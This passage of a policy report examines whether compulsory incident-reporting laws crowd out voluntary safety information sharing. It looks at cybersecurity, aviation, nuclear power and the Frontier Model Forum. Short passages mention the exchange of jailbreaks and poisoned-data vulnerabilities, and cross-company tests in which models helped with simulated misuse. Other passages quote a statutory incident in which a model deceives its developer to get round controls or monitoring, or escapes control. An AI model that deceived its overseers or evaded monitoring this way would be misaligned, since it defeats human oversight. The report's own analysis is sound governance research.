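| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which President Biden signed in March 2022, is unlikely to have caused the decline in AIS participation. AIS went from 304 participants in 2020 to 105 in 2024, and 154 of the 199 lost had gone by 2021, before the Act was signed. The Act's reporting duty has not yet taken effect, and participation rose in 2024, when CISA published its proposed rule.

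The 2015 Act's protections were in force throughout the decline, so legal protection was not enough to keep participants. The DHS Office of Inspector General blames CISA for not doing enough to recruit new participants and reduce its reliance on a few large contributors. This explains why AIS failed to replace the participants it lost better than it explains why half the participants left within a year.

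Another likely cause is that participants got too little from AIS. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2022) had already found limited progress in improving the information's quality in 2019 and 2020, while participation was still growing. In the later joint report by the inspectors general, the Department of Commerce complained that many indicators lacked the context needed to tell whether they were still relevant. The Treasury's security centre had received information from CISA weeks or months after the attackers were active. If r, the value of what peers send in return, is that low, even a small burden from taking part is a reason to leave.

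The private participants the auditors interviewed called AIS useful, but only 10 of the 135 participants asked for their views replied. Participants who valued the system were probably more likely to reply, so this is another possible selection effect.

The number of indicators is an even worse measure of cooperation than the number of participants. Most of the collapse in 2022 happened because one federal agency, which had supplied about 9 million indicators, stopped participating. It left over unspecified security concerns, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The recovery in 2024 came mainly from one cybersecurity platform that joined in March of that year and added more than 4 million indicators to each of two collections. Without that platform, the total would have been below 2.3 million. A researcher who used these totals to test the effect of a law would mostly be measuring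 the decisions of two organisations.

### Compulsory incident reports in the United States and Europe

CIRCIA will require operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies, to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. Congress left the details to CISA, which published a proposed rule in April 2024 and missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule. In February 2026 the agency invited further comments, according to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). By July it expected to finish the rule in September, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the rule reached the White House for review on 1 October and was still pending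 on 10 November. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

CIRCIA therefore provides no evidence yet of how a reporting duty affects voluntary sharing. The delay could still help researchers, because ISACs could start counting their members' contributions before the duty takes effect. But the law would influence even those early counts, since companies have known since 2022 that the duty was coming.

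Congress tried to protect companies that file compulsory reports. Nobody can sue a company solely because it submitted a report, and courts cannot admit the report as evidence. Regulators generally cannot base enforcement on information they have only from the report, unless they accept it in place of one they require themselves. If a company does not report and CISA subpoenas it, the agency can pass what it obtains to regulators or prosecutors. A company therefore gains by reporting before it is subpoenaed, much as in Kaplow and Shavell's model. The same protections cover voluntary reports of incidents that companies are not required to report.

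The statute also lets a company have an ISAC file the mandatory report on its behalf. This could save work and help the ISAC warn other members sooner. But it could also lead members to see the ISAC as an arm of the government, unless it keeps the information they share in confidence apart from the reports it files for them.

The US government is still trying to increase voluntary sharing while the rule is pending. On 7 December 2026 the Trump administration told regulators to review their policies and encourage companies to share more information with the government and with one another, according to *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing* (Geller, 2026).

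The European Union has gone further with compulsory reporting. Its NIS2 directive requires companies in essential sectors such as energy, transport and health to send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. Member states must set a maximum fine for the most important companies of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. DORA, a separate regulation, has required financial companies to report major computer incidents since January 2025.

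Both laws also provide for voluntary exchange. NIS2 requires member states to help companies set up sharing arrangements, and DORA allows financial companies to exchange threat information within trusted groups. Under both laws, companies must tell the authorities that they belong to such an arrangement, but they don't have to hand over everything they exchange in it. NIS2 also addresses the fear that sharing information will create new legal duties for a company. A voluntary notification to the authorities must not create obligations that the company would not otherwise have had, but this protection does not cover messages to rivals.

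European companies do not get an antitrust exemption like the one in the American Act. DORA requires sharing arrangements to respect the EU's guidelines on competition policy, so the companies' lawyers still have to check each arrangement against ordinary competition law.

There appear to be no public data on how much information companies shared voluntarily before and after NIS2 or DORA, and counts of compulsory incident reports do not measure voluntary sharing. Member states had to write NIS2 into national law by October 2024, and the European Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 for failing to do so fully. Because the states acted at different times, researchers could compare voluntary sharing by ISAC members in countries that adopted the rules earlier and later, provided that the ISACs kept suitable records.

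### Aviation: immunity for minor mistakes and compulsory reports of accidents

In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) regard industry consortia as key to improving safety in aviation and nuclear power, and draw lessons for AI from both industries. Both have had strong regulators throughout, so their histories show how voluntary schemes can work alongside mandates, rather than whether such schemes can replace mandates.

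American aviation's confidential reporting scheme grew out of one airline's safety warning not reaching another. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about their approach. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped a crash after the same misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

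The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but many pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the reports and has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) ever since. Analysts read each report, may call the reporter, and send back the part of the form with the reporter's name. They then remove identifying details and add the report to a public database. If they see an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA or others who can act on it. ASRS has received more than two million reports.

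Pilots also get limited immunity. The FAA may not use a report to ASRS in enforcement unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the agency learns of a violation another way, it can still record the violation, but it will waive a fine or suspension if the pilot filed a report within ten days. The waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent, did not show that the pilot was unqualified, and was the pilot's first in five years, so the FAA can still punish recklessness and repeated carelessness.

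Airlines must still notify the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, of any accident and of certain serious incidents. A report to ASRS does not satisfy that duty, and ASRS passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names attached. The mandatory system covers events that are hard to hide, and ASRS adds near misses that investigators would seldom discover otherwise.

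The regulator takes part in airlines' own reporting schemes, called Aviation Safety Action Programs (ASAP). A pilot or mechanic reports a mistake to a committee with one member each from the airline, the FAA and usually the employees' union. The committee looks for the cause and agrees on a remedy, such as extra training. If the committee accepts the report, the FAA does not seek a legal penalty, and the airline generally agrees not to punish the employee. The committee excludes reports that appear to involve crime, drugs or alcohol, deliberate falsification or intentional disregard for safety.

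ASAP shows that people can keep sharing information even when an enforcer sees it, provided that they trust the enforcer's promise. Employers, and not only regulators, can undermine that trust. In the late 2000s the pilots' programmes at American Airlines, Delta and Comair lapsed after airlines and unions disagreed about protecting pilots from discipline by their employer. AI researchers could face a similar problem if the law protected their company's reports but let the company punish the person who wrote them.

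ASRS and ASAP mainly protect individuals. The Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme is closer to an AI forum, in which companies exchange information with each other. Since 2007, airlines have sent flight data and safety reports to MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, which removes the airlines' names and looks for hazards across the industry. An airline can compare its results with those of the industry as a whole but cannot see a named rival's, and the FAA has agreed not to use the data for enforcement.

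Evidence from aviation suggests that people will volunteer accounts of minor mistakes for decades while reporting serious ones is strictly mandatory. It doesn't allow a before-and-after test of whether mandates displace voluntary reporting, because airlines already had to report accidents when the voluntary schemes began.

### Nuclear power: peer pressure with a regulator behind it

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Staff at another plant had dealt with a similar valve failure in 1977, but the lessons had not reached the staff at Three Mile Island. The accident also threatened every company in the industry, because the public and the government might turn against nuclear power as a whole.

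Every operator of a commercial nuclear power plant in the United States belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, INPO sends a team that includes experienced staff from other companies to each plant. The team observes the work for several days and writes a confidential evaluation. Each plant gets a rating, and chief executives learn how their plants compare at a private annual meeting. Executives whose plants are rated poorly have to face competitors who know that an accident at one company's plant could close their own.

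Insurance gives members another reason to take the ratings seriously. The industry's mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when setting premiums. The Price-Anderson Act, a federal law, also requires every reactor operator to contribute if an accident at any American plant exhausts that plant's own liability insurance. The contribution can exceed $150 million per reactor. This resembles the remedy that Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn proposed for information-sharing bodies, because each company bears part of the cost of another's failure.

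The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) backs these arrangements with its own inspectors at every plant and the power to shut a reactor down. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without result. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the plant's owner, and the company's top executives soon left. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a history of INPO, Joseph Rees argues that INPO's influence depends on the NRC's power in the background.

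Plants must report specified events to the NRC. INPO studies these reports together with what members send it in confidence, then distributes the lessons. A reporting law can support voluntary exchange in this way if the body that runs the exchange can read the reports.

INPO gave the NRC some of its reports on condition that the agency kept them confidential, and a campaign group sued to obtain them. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled for the NRC in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC*. The court gave stronger protection to information that a company supplies voluntarily than to information the government compels, partly because disclosure could lead companies to stop volunteering it. The campaign group had argued that the NRC could have demanded the reports. That would have secured the documents, but they might have been less candid.

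In 1985 the NRC held back from writing detailed rules on training because the industry had voluntarily agreed to have INPO accredit its programmes. A court ruled in 1990 that Congress had required binding rules, and the NRC issued them in 1993. INPO continued to accredit programmes after that because the NRC accepted accreditation as a way to comply. The case concerns training standards, so it does not show whether operators remained as open with one another.

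### Who receives the information and what they can do with it

| Scheme | Who receives the information | Use in enforcement | What those who stay out lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| FS-ISAC | The ISAC's staff, then other members | Not designed for enforcement; American law limits regulatory use of shared indicators | Alerts and contacts |
| E-ISAC | A separate branch of the body that enforces standards | Staff may not pass reports to enforcement colleagues | Detailed warnings; failing to send compulsory reports breaks a standard |
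| AIS | CISA, then participants | Regulators may not use it against lawful activities | Free indicators of uneven quality |
| ASRS | NASA | Barred, except for accidents and crimes | A chance to avoid a fine or suspension |
| ASAP | A committee that includes the FAA | No legal penalty if the committee accepts the report | Protection for employees and early knowledge of mistakes |
| INPO | INPO's staff and visiting peers | The NRC does its own inspections and enforcement | Insurance cover and standing with peers |

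A common way to make sharing safe is to have one body receive reports and another enforce the rules, as ASRS and the E-ISAC do. Under ASAP, the FAA instead sits on the committees and has promised not to punish conduct disclosed in the reports they accept. All of these schemes try to ensure that people and companies are not worse off for reporting voluntarily. Authorities can still punish the same conduct if they learn of it independently, at least when it is serious.

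The schemes differ more in what they offer members. AIS had strong legal protection but lost two thirds of its participants, while INPO has kept every operator. A company that left AIS gave up a free supply of indicators that it might barely use, whereas an operator that left INPO would lose its insurance and attract the NRC's attention. Legal protection can remove a reason not to share information, but members also need a worthwhile benefit in return, or something to lose if they leave.

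This comparison supports only limited conclusions because INPO differs in other ways too. It has far fewer members, they share the memory of a disaster, and customers cannot tell their electricity apart from a competitor's. Any of these differences could explain why nuclear operators cooperate. Unlike those operators, AI companies compete on the quality of their models and may give away an advantage by explaining how they fixed a flaw.

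Case histories also favour bodies that lasted, such as ASRS and INPO, and much of the praise for these two comes from the bodies themselves or from people who worked with them. The rail scheme modelled on aviation's, which few companies joined, gets less attention. Protected and separate schemes might look less reliable if researchers studied every attempt at a sharing body, including those that closed quietly.

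The kind of information shared also matters. A bank that warns others about malicious software is describing an outsider's attack, but an AI company that reports a dangerous capability or a failed safeguard is describing a fault in its own product, which is more likely to interest a plaintiff or a regulator. Aviation and nuclear power are closer to AI, because a pilot or plant operator who reports a near miss is often admitting a mistake. But investigators in those industries have decades of experience in judging which mistakes are inadvertent and which are reckless. AI regulators have no comparable experience in deciding which admissions to forgive.

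## What AI companies have shared with one another since 2023

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The founders wanted it to set up secure ways for companies and governments to share information about AI safety, but its members did not sign an agreement to share until March 2025. Before then, the FMF arranged a few briefings to alert researchers at the other companies to several jailbreaks Anthropic had published and to OpenAI's published reports on attempts to misuse its models. Anthropic and OpenAI gave up little through these briefings, because they were publishing the findings anyway.

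### The agreement of March 2025

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) spent about a year working with its members' experts and lawyers to decide what the companies could exchange and what legal protections they needed, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. All six members signed the agreement, which covers three categories of information. The categories differ in what they reveal about the company that shares the information.

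| Category | Examples | What a contributor reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks, poisoned training data | A flaw in its own model, and often in its rivals' models too |
| Threats | Likely attackers, their methods, signs of an attack | Mostly an outsider's conduct |
| Capabilities of concern | Help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, ability to act autonomously | How advanced and how dangerous its own model is |

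Of the information AI companies share, threat reports are the most similar to what banks exchange through their Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC). News of a capability of concern is more sensitive, because rivals can learn from it how far a company's research has got and a regulator could take an interest.

Recipients may use what they learn only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety or security. For example, a company that receives a rival's jailbreak may add it to its automated tests, monitor its own service for it, or generate similar prompts and train its model to resist them. The restriction should reduce c, the competitive cost of sharing, because a rival is not allowed to use the information to build a better product. But one of the nine purposes is safety research in general, and outsiders cannot tell what a recipient counts as safety research.

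The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) says its legal and technical safeguards allow candid exchange while protecting intellectual property and complying with antitrust law, but it has published little about how they work. In November 2025, Felstead found "very few public details" about the information-sharing mechanism. In its announcement and two later accounts, the FMF does not say whether contributors can stay anonymous, who checks how recipients use the information, or what happens to a member that contributes nothing. Without those details, outsiders cannot judge how easily a member could free-ride.

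### What the members exchanged

By February 2026, members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The FMF had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, such as questions about biology that could come from either a student or an attacker. The FMF reported that members had shared the information the agreement covers, but none of its examples is clearly about a capability of concern. The list is short, so the omission may be chance, but it could also be because companies are most reluctant to share information about these capabilities, where they have the most to lose.

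In its May 2026 account, the FMF credited the exchange with improvements at member companies but still described it as a pilot among members. In both accounts, the FMF said it hoped to include other frontier developers.

Neither account says how many warnings were sent, how many members sent them, or gives an example of a flaw that a recipient fixed. One or two companies could have supplied almost all the information, as one federal agency did for the American government's automated system. The FMF's executive director told Congress in June that sharing channels should favour useful signals over volume (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). Even so, the FMF could publish how many members contribute and how quickly recipients act without revealing secrets.

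### Warnings about copied models

The best-known exchange concerns distillation, which means training one AI model on another's answers. Companies often do this legitimately, for instance to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The FMF calls distillation adversarial when someone uses it to copy a model's abilities without permission. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the FMF to detect attempts at adversarial distillation by Chinese competitors.

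The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains the safety argument that a copy can acquire a model's abilities without its safeguards. Meserole told Congress that copying could help a rival state build up its own AI faster and use it in cyberattacks. Meserole also warned that if a developer releases a copied model openly, criminals anywhere can run it and no company can block them.

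The companies have an equally clear commercial reason for the exchange. American developers have spent huge sums on their models and expect customers to pay for access, but a competitor can use those models' outputs to train a similar system for much less. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* presents the exchange as a defence of the companies' commercial edge and pricing power.

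A company that cared only about profit and one that cared only about safety would both have shared these warnings, so the exchange does not show which motive mattered more. For the three companies, c was probably close to zero, because the competitor most likely to lose was outside the group. The warnings show that rivals can work together on a sensitive problem when their interests coincide. But they described an outsider's conduct, so they do not show that a company would tell its rivals about its own failures. Knowing whether the three passed the same warnings to smaller American developers, which compete with them but could also be copied, would be more informative.

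### Cooperation outside the Frontier Model Forum

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's models and published the results, some of them unflattering. Anthropic reported, for example, that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. The exercise is better evidence of candour than the FMF's accounts, because each company let a competitor publicise its weaknesses. But the tests covered models already available to the public, so either company could have run many of them without the other's help. A joint test before release would give a developer time to fix what its rival found.

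A more ambitious plan began in July 2026, when Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, called for an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful AI systems before release. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027. They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). There was no public sign of a launch by early December 2026.

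Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese summary of The Information's report, adds that the chief executives of Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia had publicly opposed the plan. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

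SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, clarify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. Its organisers had not decided whether it would run tests itself, since a government centre already does some testing. They did not expect to include Meta or most developers of open models in the first round of assessments. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, had already accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety.

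The organisers' model is FINRA, the body that regulates American stockbrokers, whose powers depend on law. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) explains that brokerage firms must join FINRA in order to trade, that it can fine or expel them, and that a federal agency approves its rules. Without legal backing, SAFA could not force a company to join or fine one that refused. Thomas proposed instead that Congress require large developers to join the FMF and give it the power to make binding rules under a federal agency. The mandatory system would then draw its staff and expertise from voluntary cooperation.

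In the latest exchange, which was public, OpenAI's leaders proposed on 30 November 2026 that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and suggested measuring this by how well a model predicts text. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's figures on that measure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to collaborate. Kaplan also argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and would be easy to game. No law required Anthropic to publish these figures, which its rivals could use to compare their progress with its own. But such figures are much less useful for preventing harm than a description of a particular dangerous ability.

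### Cooperation and regulation on one timeline

| Date | Cooperation between companies | Binding rules |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Four companies found the FMF | The EU is negotiating its AI Act, proposed in 2021 |
| 2024 | FMF members negotiate a sharing agreement | The AI Act enters into force in August; California's governor vetoes a frontier AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September |
| March 2025 | All six FMF members sign the agreement | California and New York legislators are considering new bills |
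| Summer 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models | The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models start to apply in August |
| Late 2025 | The FMF continues to develop its sharing protocols | California's governor signs a reporting law in September and New York's governor signs one in December |
| January–May 2026 | The FMF reports its first exchanges; three members share warnings about copying | California's law takes effect on 1 January |
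| July–September 2026 | Hassabis proposes a standards body; three companies plan SAFA | The European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models from 2 August; a US federal plan stalls |
| November–December 2026 | OpenAI proposes a capability measure and Anthropic publishes its figures | The state and EU laws remain in force |

Visible cooperation increased as the companies began with briefings on published work, then signed an agreement, and later planned a standards body. This could mean that cooperation grew despite the mandates. No company is known to have left the FMF when the European duties or California's law began to apply. This is evidence against the strongest version of the displacement claim, in which companies stop cooperating once a law exposes them to penalties. It is not evidence against a milder version, because the public record would look the same if a member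 had stayed in the FMF and kept sending routine jailbreaks but held back its most troubling findings.

The FMF's February account is particularly weak evidence on this point. It appeared less than seven weeks after California's law took effect and described the previous year's work, so most of the exchanges it covered probably happened before the law applied.

Another reading is that the companies cooperated to avert or shape regulation. The timing of the sharing agreement fits an attempt to avert regulation. Members began negotiating while California was considering SB 1047, and they signed before any American state had enacted a reporting law for frontier AI. But the governor vetoed SB 1047 about six months before they signed. If that bill had been their main reason for negotiating, they would have had less reason to finish after the veto.

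The planned standards body fits an attempt to shape regulation better than an attempt to avert it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic wanted a body with federal oversight and continued without that oversight after the federal plan failed. In economic models of regulatory threat, companies do less when a law becomes less likely. The threat of regulation remained, though, because the White House had indicated that the government might still become involved. If SAFA's incident-reporting rules existed before Congress acted, legislators might adopt them. The Frontier Model Forum similarly recommends that governments define reportable incidents with input from the companies that would have to report them.

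Companies can also have the same selfish reason to cooperate and to seek regulation, which is to lock in their dominance. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of this. A company with that motive would welcome both a private standards body and a law based on that body's standards. It would cooperate just as much after the law passed, so the argument that mandates remove the reason to cooperate would not apply to it.

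The third reading is that cooperation grew because AI models became more capable and caused more alarm. This best explains the timing in 2026. In February, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each described attempts to copy their models, and by early April they were sharing information about those attempts. The plan for SAFA took shape in the weeks after the Hugging Face breach. In *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, White likewise connects developers' September support for a slowdown to signs that their models could go rogue.

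Growing danger explains the 2025 agreement less well, because the companies signed it before these events. Meserole told Congress that the FMF had built its sharing mechanism in anticipation of today's capabilities, which had followed a predictable trend. That is plausible, since researchers had been measuring the trend for years, but Meserole leads the FMF and so has an interest in crediting it with foresight.

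Danger is probably the most important of the three influences on cooperation in 2026. A serious incident can lead companies to share more and legislators to propose new rules. Cooperation and regulation would then increase together even if neither affected the other, or if regulation was limiting cooperation.

### Why the record cannot yield a causal estimate

There is almost no period before the mandates to use as a baseline. FMF members signed their agreement about four months before the European duties began to apply and nine months before California's law did. They spent part of that time designing the protocols. Even a complete record of warnings would therefore cover the start of a new system, when the number of warnings would probably rise whatever the law required.

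There is also no good comparison group. All six members agreed to share at the same time, and all offer AI models in California and Europe. Thomas notes that Elon Musk's AI company was the only major frontier developer outside the FMF, but it is only one company and operates in the same markets.

Six companies would be too few even for a well-designed experiment. Suppose that a law applied to three of them, chosen at random, and that each of those three then shared less than any of the other three. There are 20 ways to choose three companies out of six, so this pattern would arise one time in 20 even if the law had no effect. That is the strongest result possible if researchers looked only at how the companies ranked. In practice the test would be weaker, because if the three regulated companies shared less, the others would receive less and might also cut back, which would hide some of the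 law's effect.

Voluntary effort can also fall for reasons unrelated to regulation. Thomas reports that Anthropic abandoned a safety guarantee for new models, and that the company said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This happened in early 2026, shortly after California's law took effect, so the dates alone might suggest that regulation had crowded out the commitment.

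The FMF could allow a better test by recording the type of each warning. If a reporting law made lawyers cautious, members should take longer to share findings that resemble reportable incidents, but share ordinary jailbreaks as quickly as before. Comparing the two types of warning within the same companies would remove influences that affect both equally, such as a general rise in attacks. The comparison would not give a precise estimate of the law's effect, but a large gap that opened soon after the law took effect would be hard to explain in other ways.

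### Antitrust law as a rival explanation

AI companies might also share little because they fear antitrust law. The main American statute, the Sherman Act, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal. They judge most others by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms, an approach known as the rule of reason.

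*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) shows that the antitrust risk depends on what companies do together. An agreement to stop developing a type of model when tests reveal a dangerous ability could be among the most useful safety measures, but it restricts output, which is a classic antitrust violation. Exchanging research is legally safer. The federal National Cooperative Research and Production Act applies the rule of reason to qualifying joint research and can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount, but it excludes agreements that restrict output.

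Felstead suggests that antitrust fears may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only released models. Commercial secrecy could also explain this, since neither company would want a competitor to examine an unreleased product.

The evidence is better that companies are unsure what they may tell one another. In comments to the American antitrust agencies, the International Center for Law & Economics cites Bloomberg's report that the companies sharing warnings about copied models were unsure how much information they could lawfully exchange. Meserole also asked Congress for clearer guidance on antitrust and export control law, and on when the public could obtain information that companies had voluntarily given to the government. Only the last concern, about public access, resembles the fear that sharing will expose a company to AI regulators.

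The agencies had made the uncertainty worse in December 2024 by withdrawing their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors. They began seeking comments on a replacement in February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *US Regulators Plan Guide for When Business Rivals Can Share Data* (2026). Federal guidance may not settle the matter, because state attorneys general also enforce antitrust law. The law firm Wiley warns in *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations* that state attorneys general are still watching information sharing between competitors. The uncertainty did not stop FMF members from signing their agreement three months after the guidelines were withdrawn, but it may have narrowed what they agreed to share.

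On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for companies to slow AI development together and asking the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, Musk's company, publicly agreed with the essay's proposals that day. Sam Altman of OpenAI added that companies did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to begin.

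Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued all four, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). The subscribers argue that the public statements amounted to an illegal agreement to develop AI more slowly than the companies would if they were competing, which would reduce the value of the subscriptions. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

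The subscribers are challenging an alleged agreement on the pace of development, and Huamani's account of the case does not mention exchanges of jailbreaks or threat reports. The case could still deter such exchanges, because lawyers may worry that messages between safety teams would become evidence of wider coordination, particularly if they described an unreleased model's capabilities.

An exemption would reduce that fear but could also protect collusion. Companies allowed to discuss when a model is safe to release could use the same conversations to delay products or keep out smaller competitors. Huamani quotes Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, as saying that "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. This objection is stronger against a broad waiver for discussions of pace than against a rule that protects only descriptions of attacks and flaws,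 which rivals can exchange without discussing prices or release dates. The 2015 cybersecurity law makes a similar distinction, and Felstead thinks it might already cover some AI safety research.

An AI mandate could make cooperation safer under antitrust law. Thomas points out that FINRA can coordinate standards among rival brokerage firms because Congress gave that system a legal basis. The subscribers who sued the AI companies complain that competitors made a private agreement; they do not object to regulation or to a request for an exemption. If a statute required the same precautions of every developer, the companies would not need to agree on them privately.

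Antitrust fears therefore explain the lack of joint pauses better than they explain why so little is known about the exchange of vulnerabilities. They also make the effect of AI laws harder to measure. The subscribers sued less than seven weeks after the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. If companies shared less in the following months, their lawyers could have been reacting to either the lawsuit or the Commission's new power.

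## How AI laws treat information that companies share voluntarily

AI laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require a company to report certain events to an authority, whether or not it has told its rivals about them. These laws therefore do not support the Frontier Model Forum's (FMF) fear that telling rivals about a problem will oblige a company to report it. But none of the laws stops an enforcer from using what a company told its rivals, so a candid message can still become evidence that the company broke a rule.

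### Who must report what

The three state laws share most of their wording. California's law is *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), known as SB 53. New York's governor reportedly threatened to veto that state's bill or replace its entire text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The resulting compromise, the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses much of California's text but sets a shorter deadline. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires yearly outside audits, which no other state does, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

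In Europe, the AI Act sets AI companies' duties, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's safety chapter, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Meta has not signed, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
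|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same | Developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, with exceptions |
| What they must report | A "critical safety incident" | Same | Same | A "serious incident" |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
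| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after forming a reasonable belief | Same as New York | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Confidentiality | Reports exempt from public records requests | Same | Same | Authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
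| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 2028 | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

All three states also require developers to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The penalties in the table apply only to "large" developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller developers have the same duty to report incidents but do not face these fines, so their duty is not a mandate in the sense used here. In Europe, developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

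The states define a critical safety incident in four ways:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

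A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out without meaningful human supervision, or a model's escape from control.

The EU definition of a serious incident is less settled. The Act counts an incident as serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that legislators wrote this definition for finished AI systems and never adapted it to the models those systems are built on. "Property" seems to mean physical objects, which would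 leave out many cyberattacks. The Commission's guidelines and the Code add serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither binds companies or courts.

### A new jailbreak

If a developer finds a prompt that bypasses its model's safeguards, and nobody has yet used the prompt to cause harm, the state laws do not require a report, because none of the four kinds of incident has occurred. The EU Act probably does not require one either. LawAI argues that near misses should count when they show a material increase in the risk a model poses, but a routine jailbreak would not meet that test.

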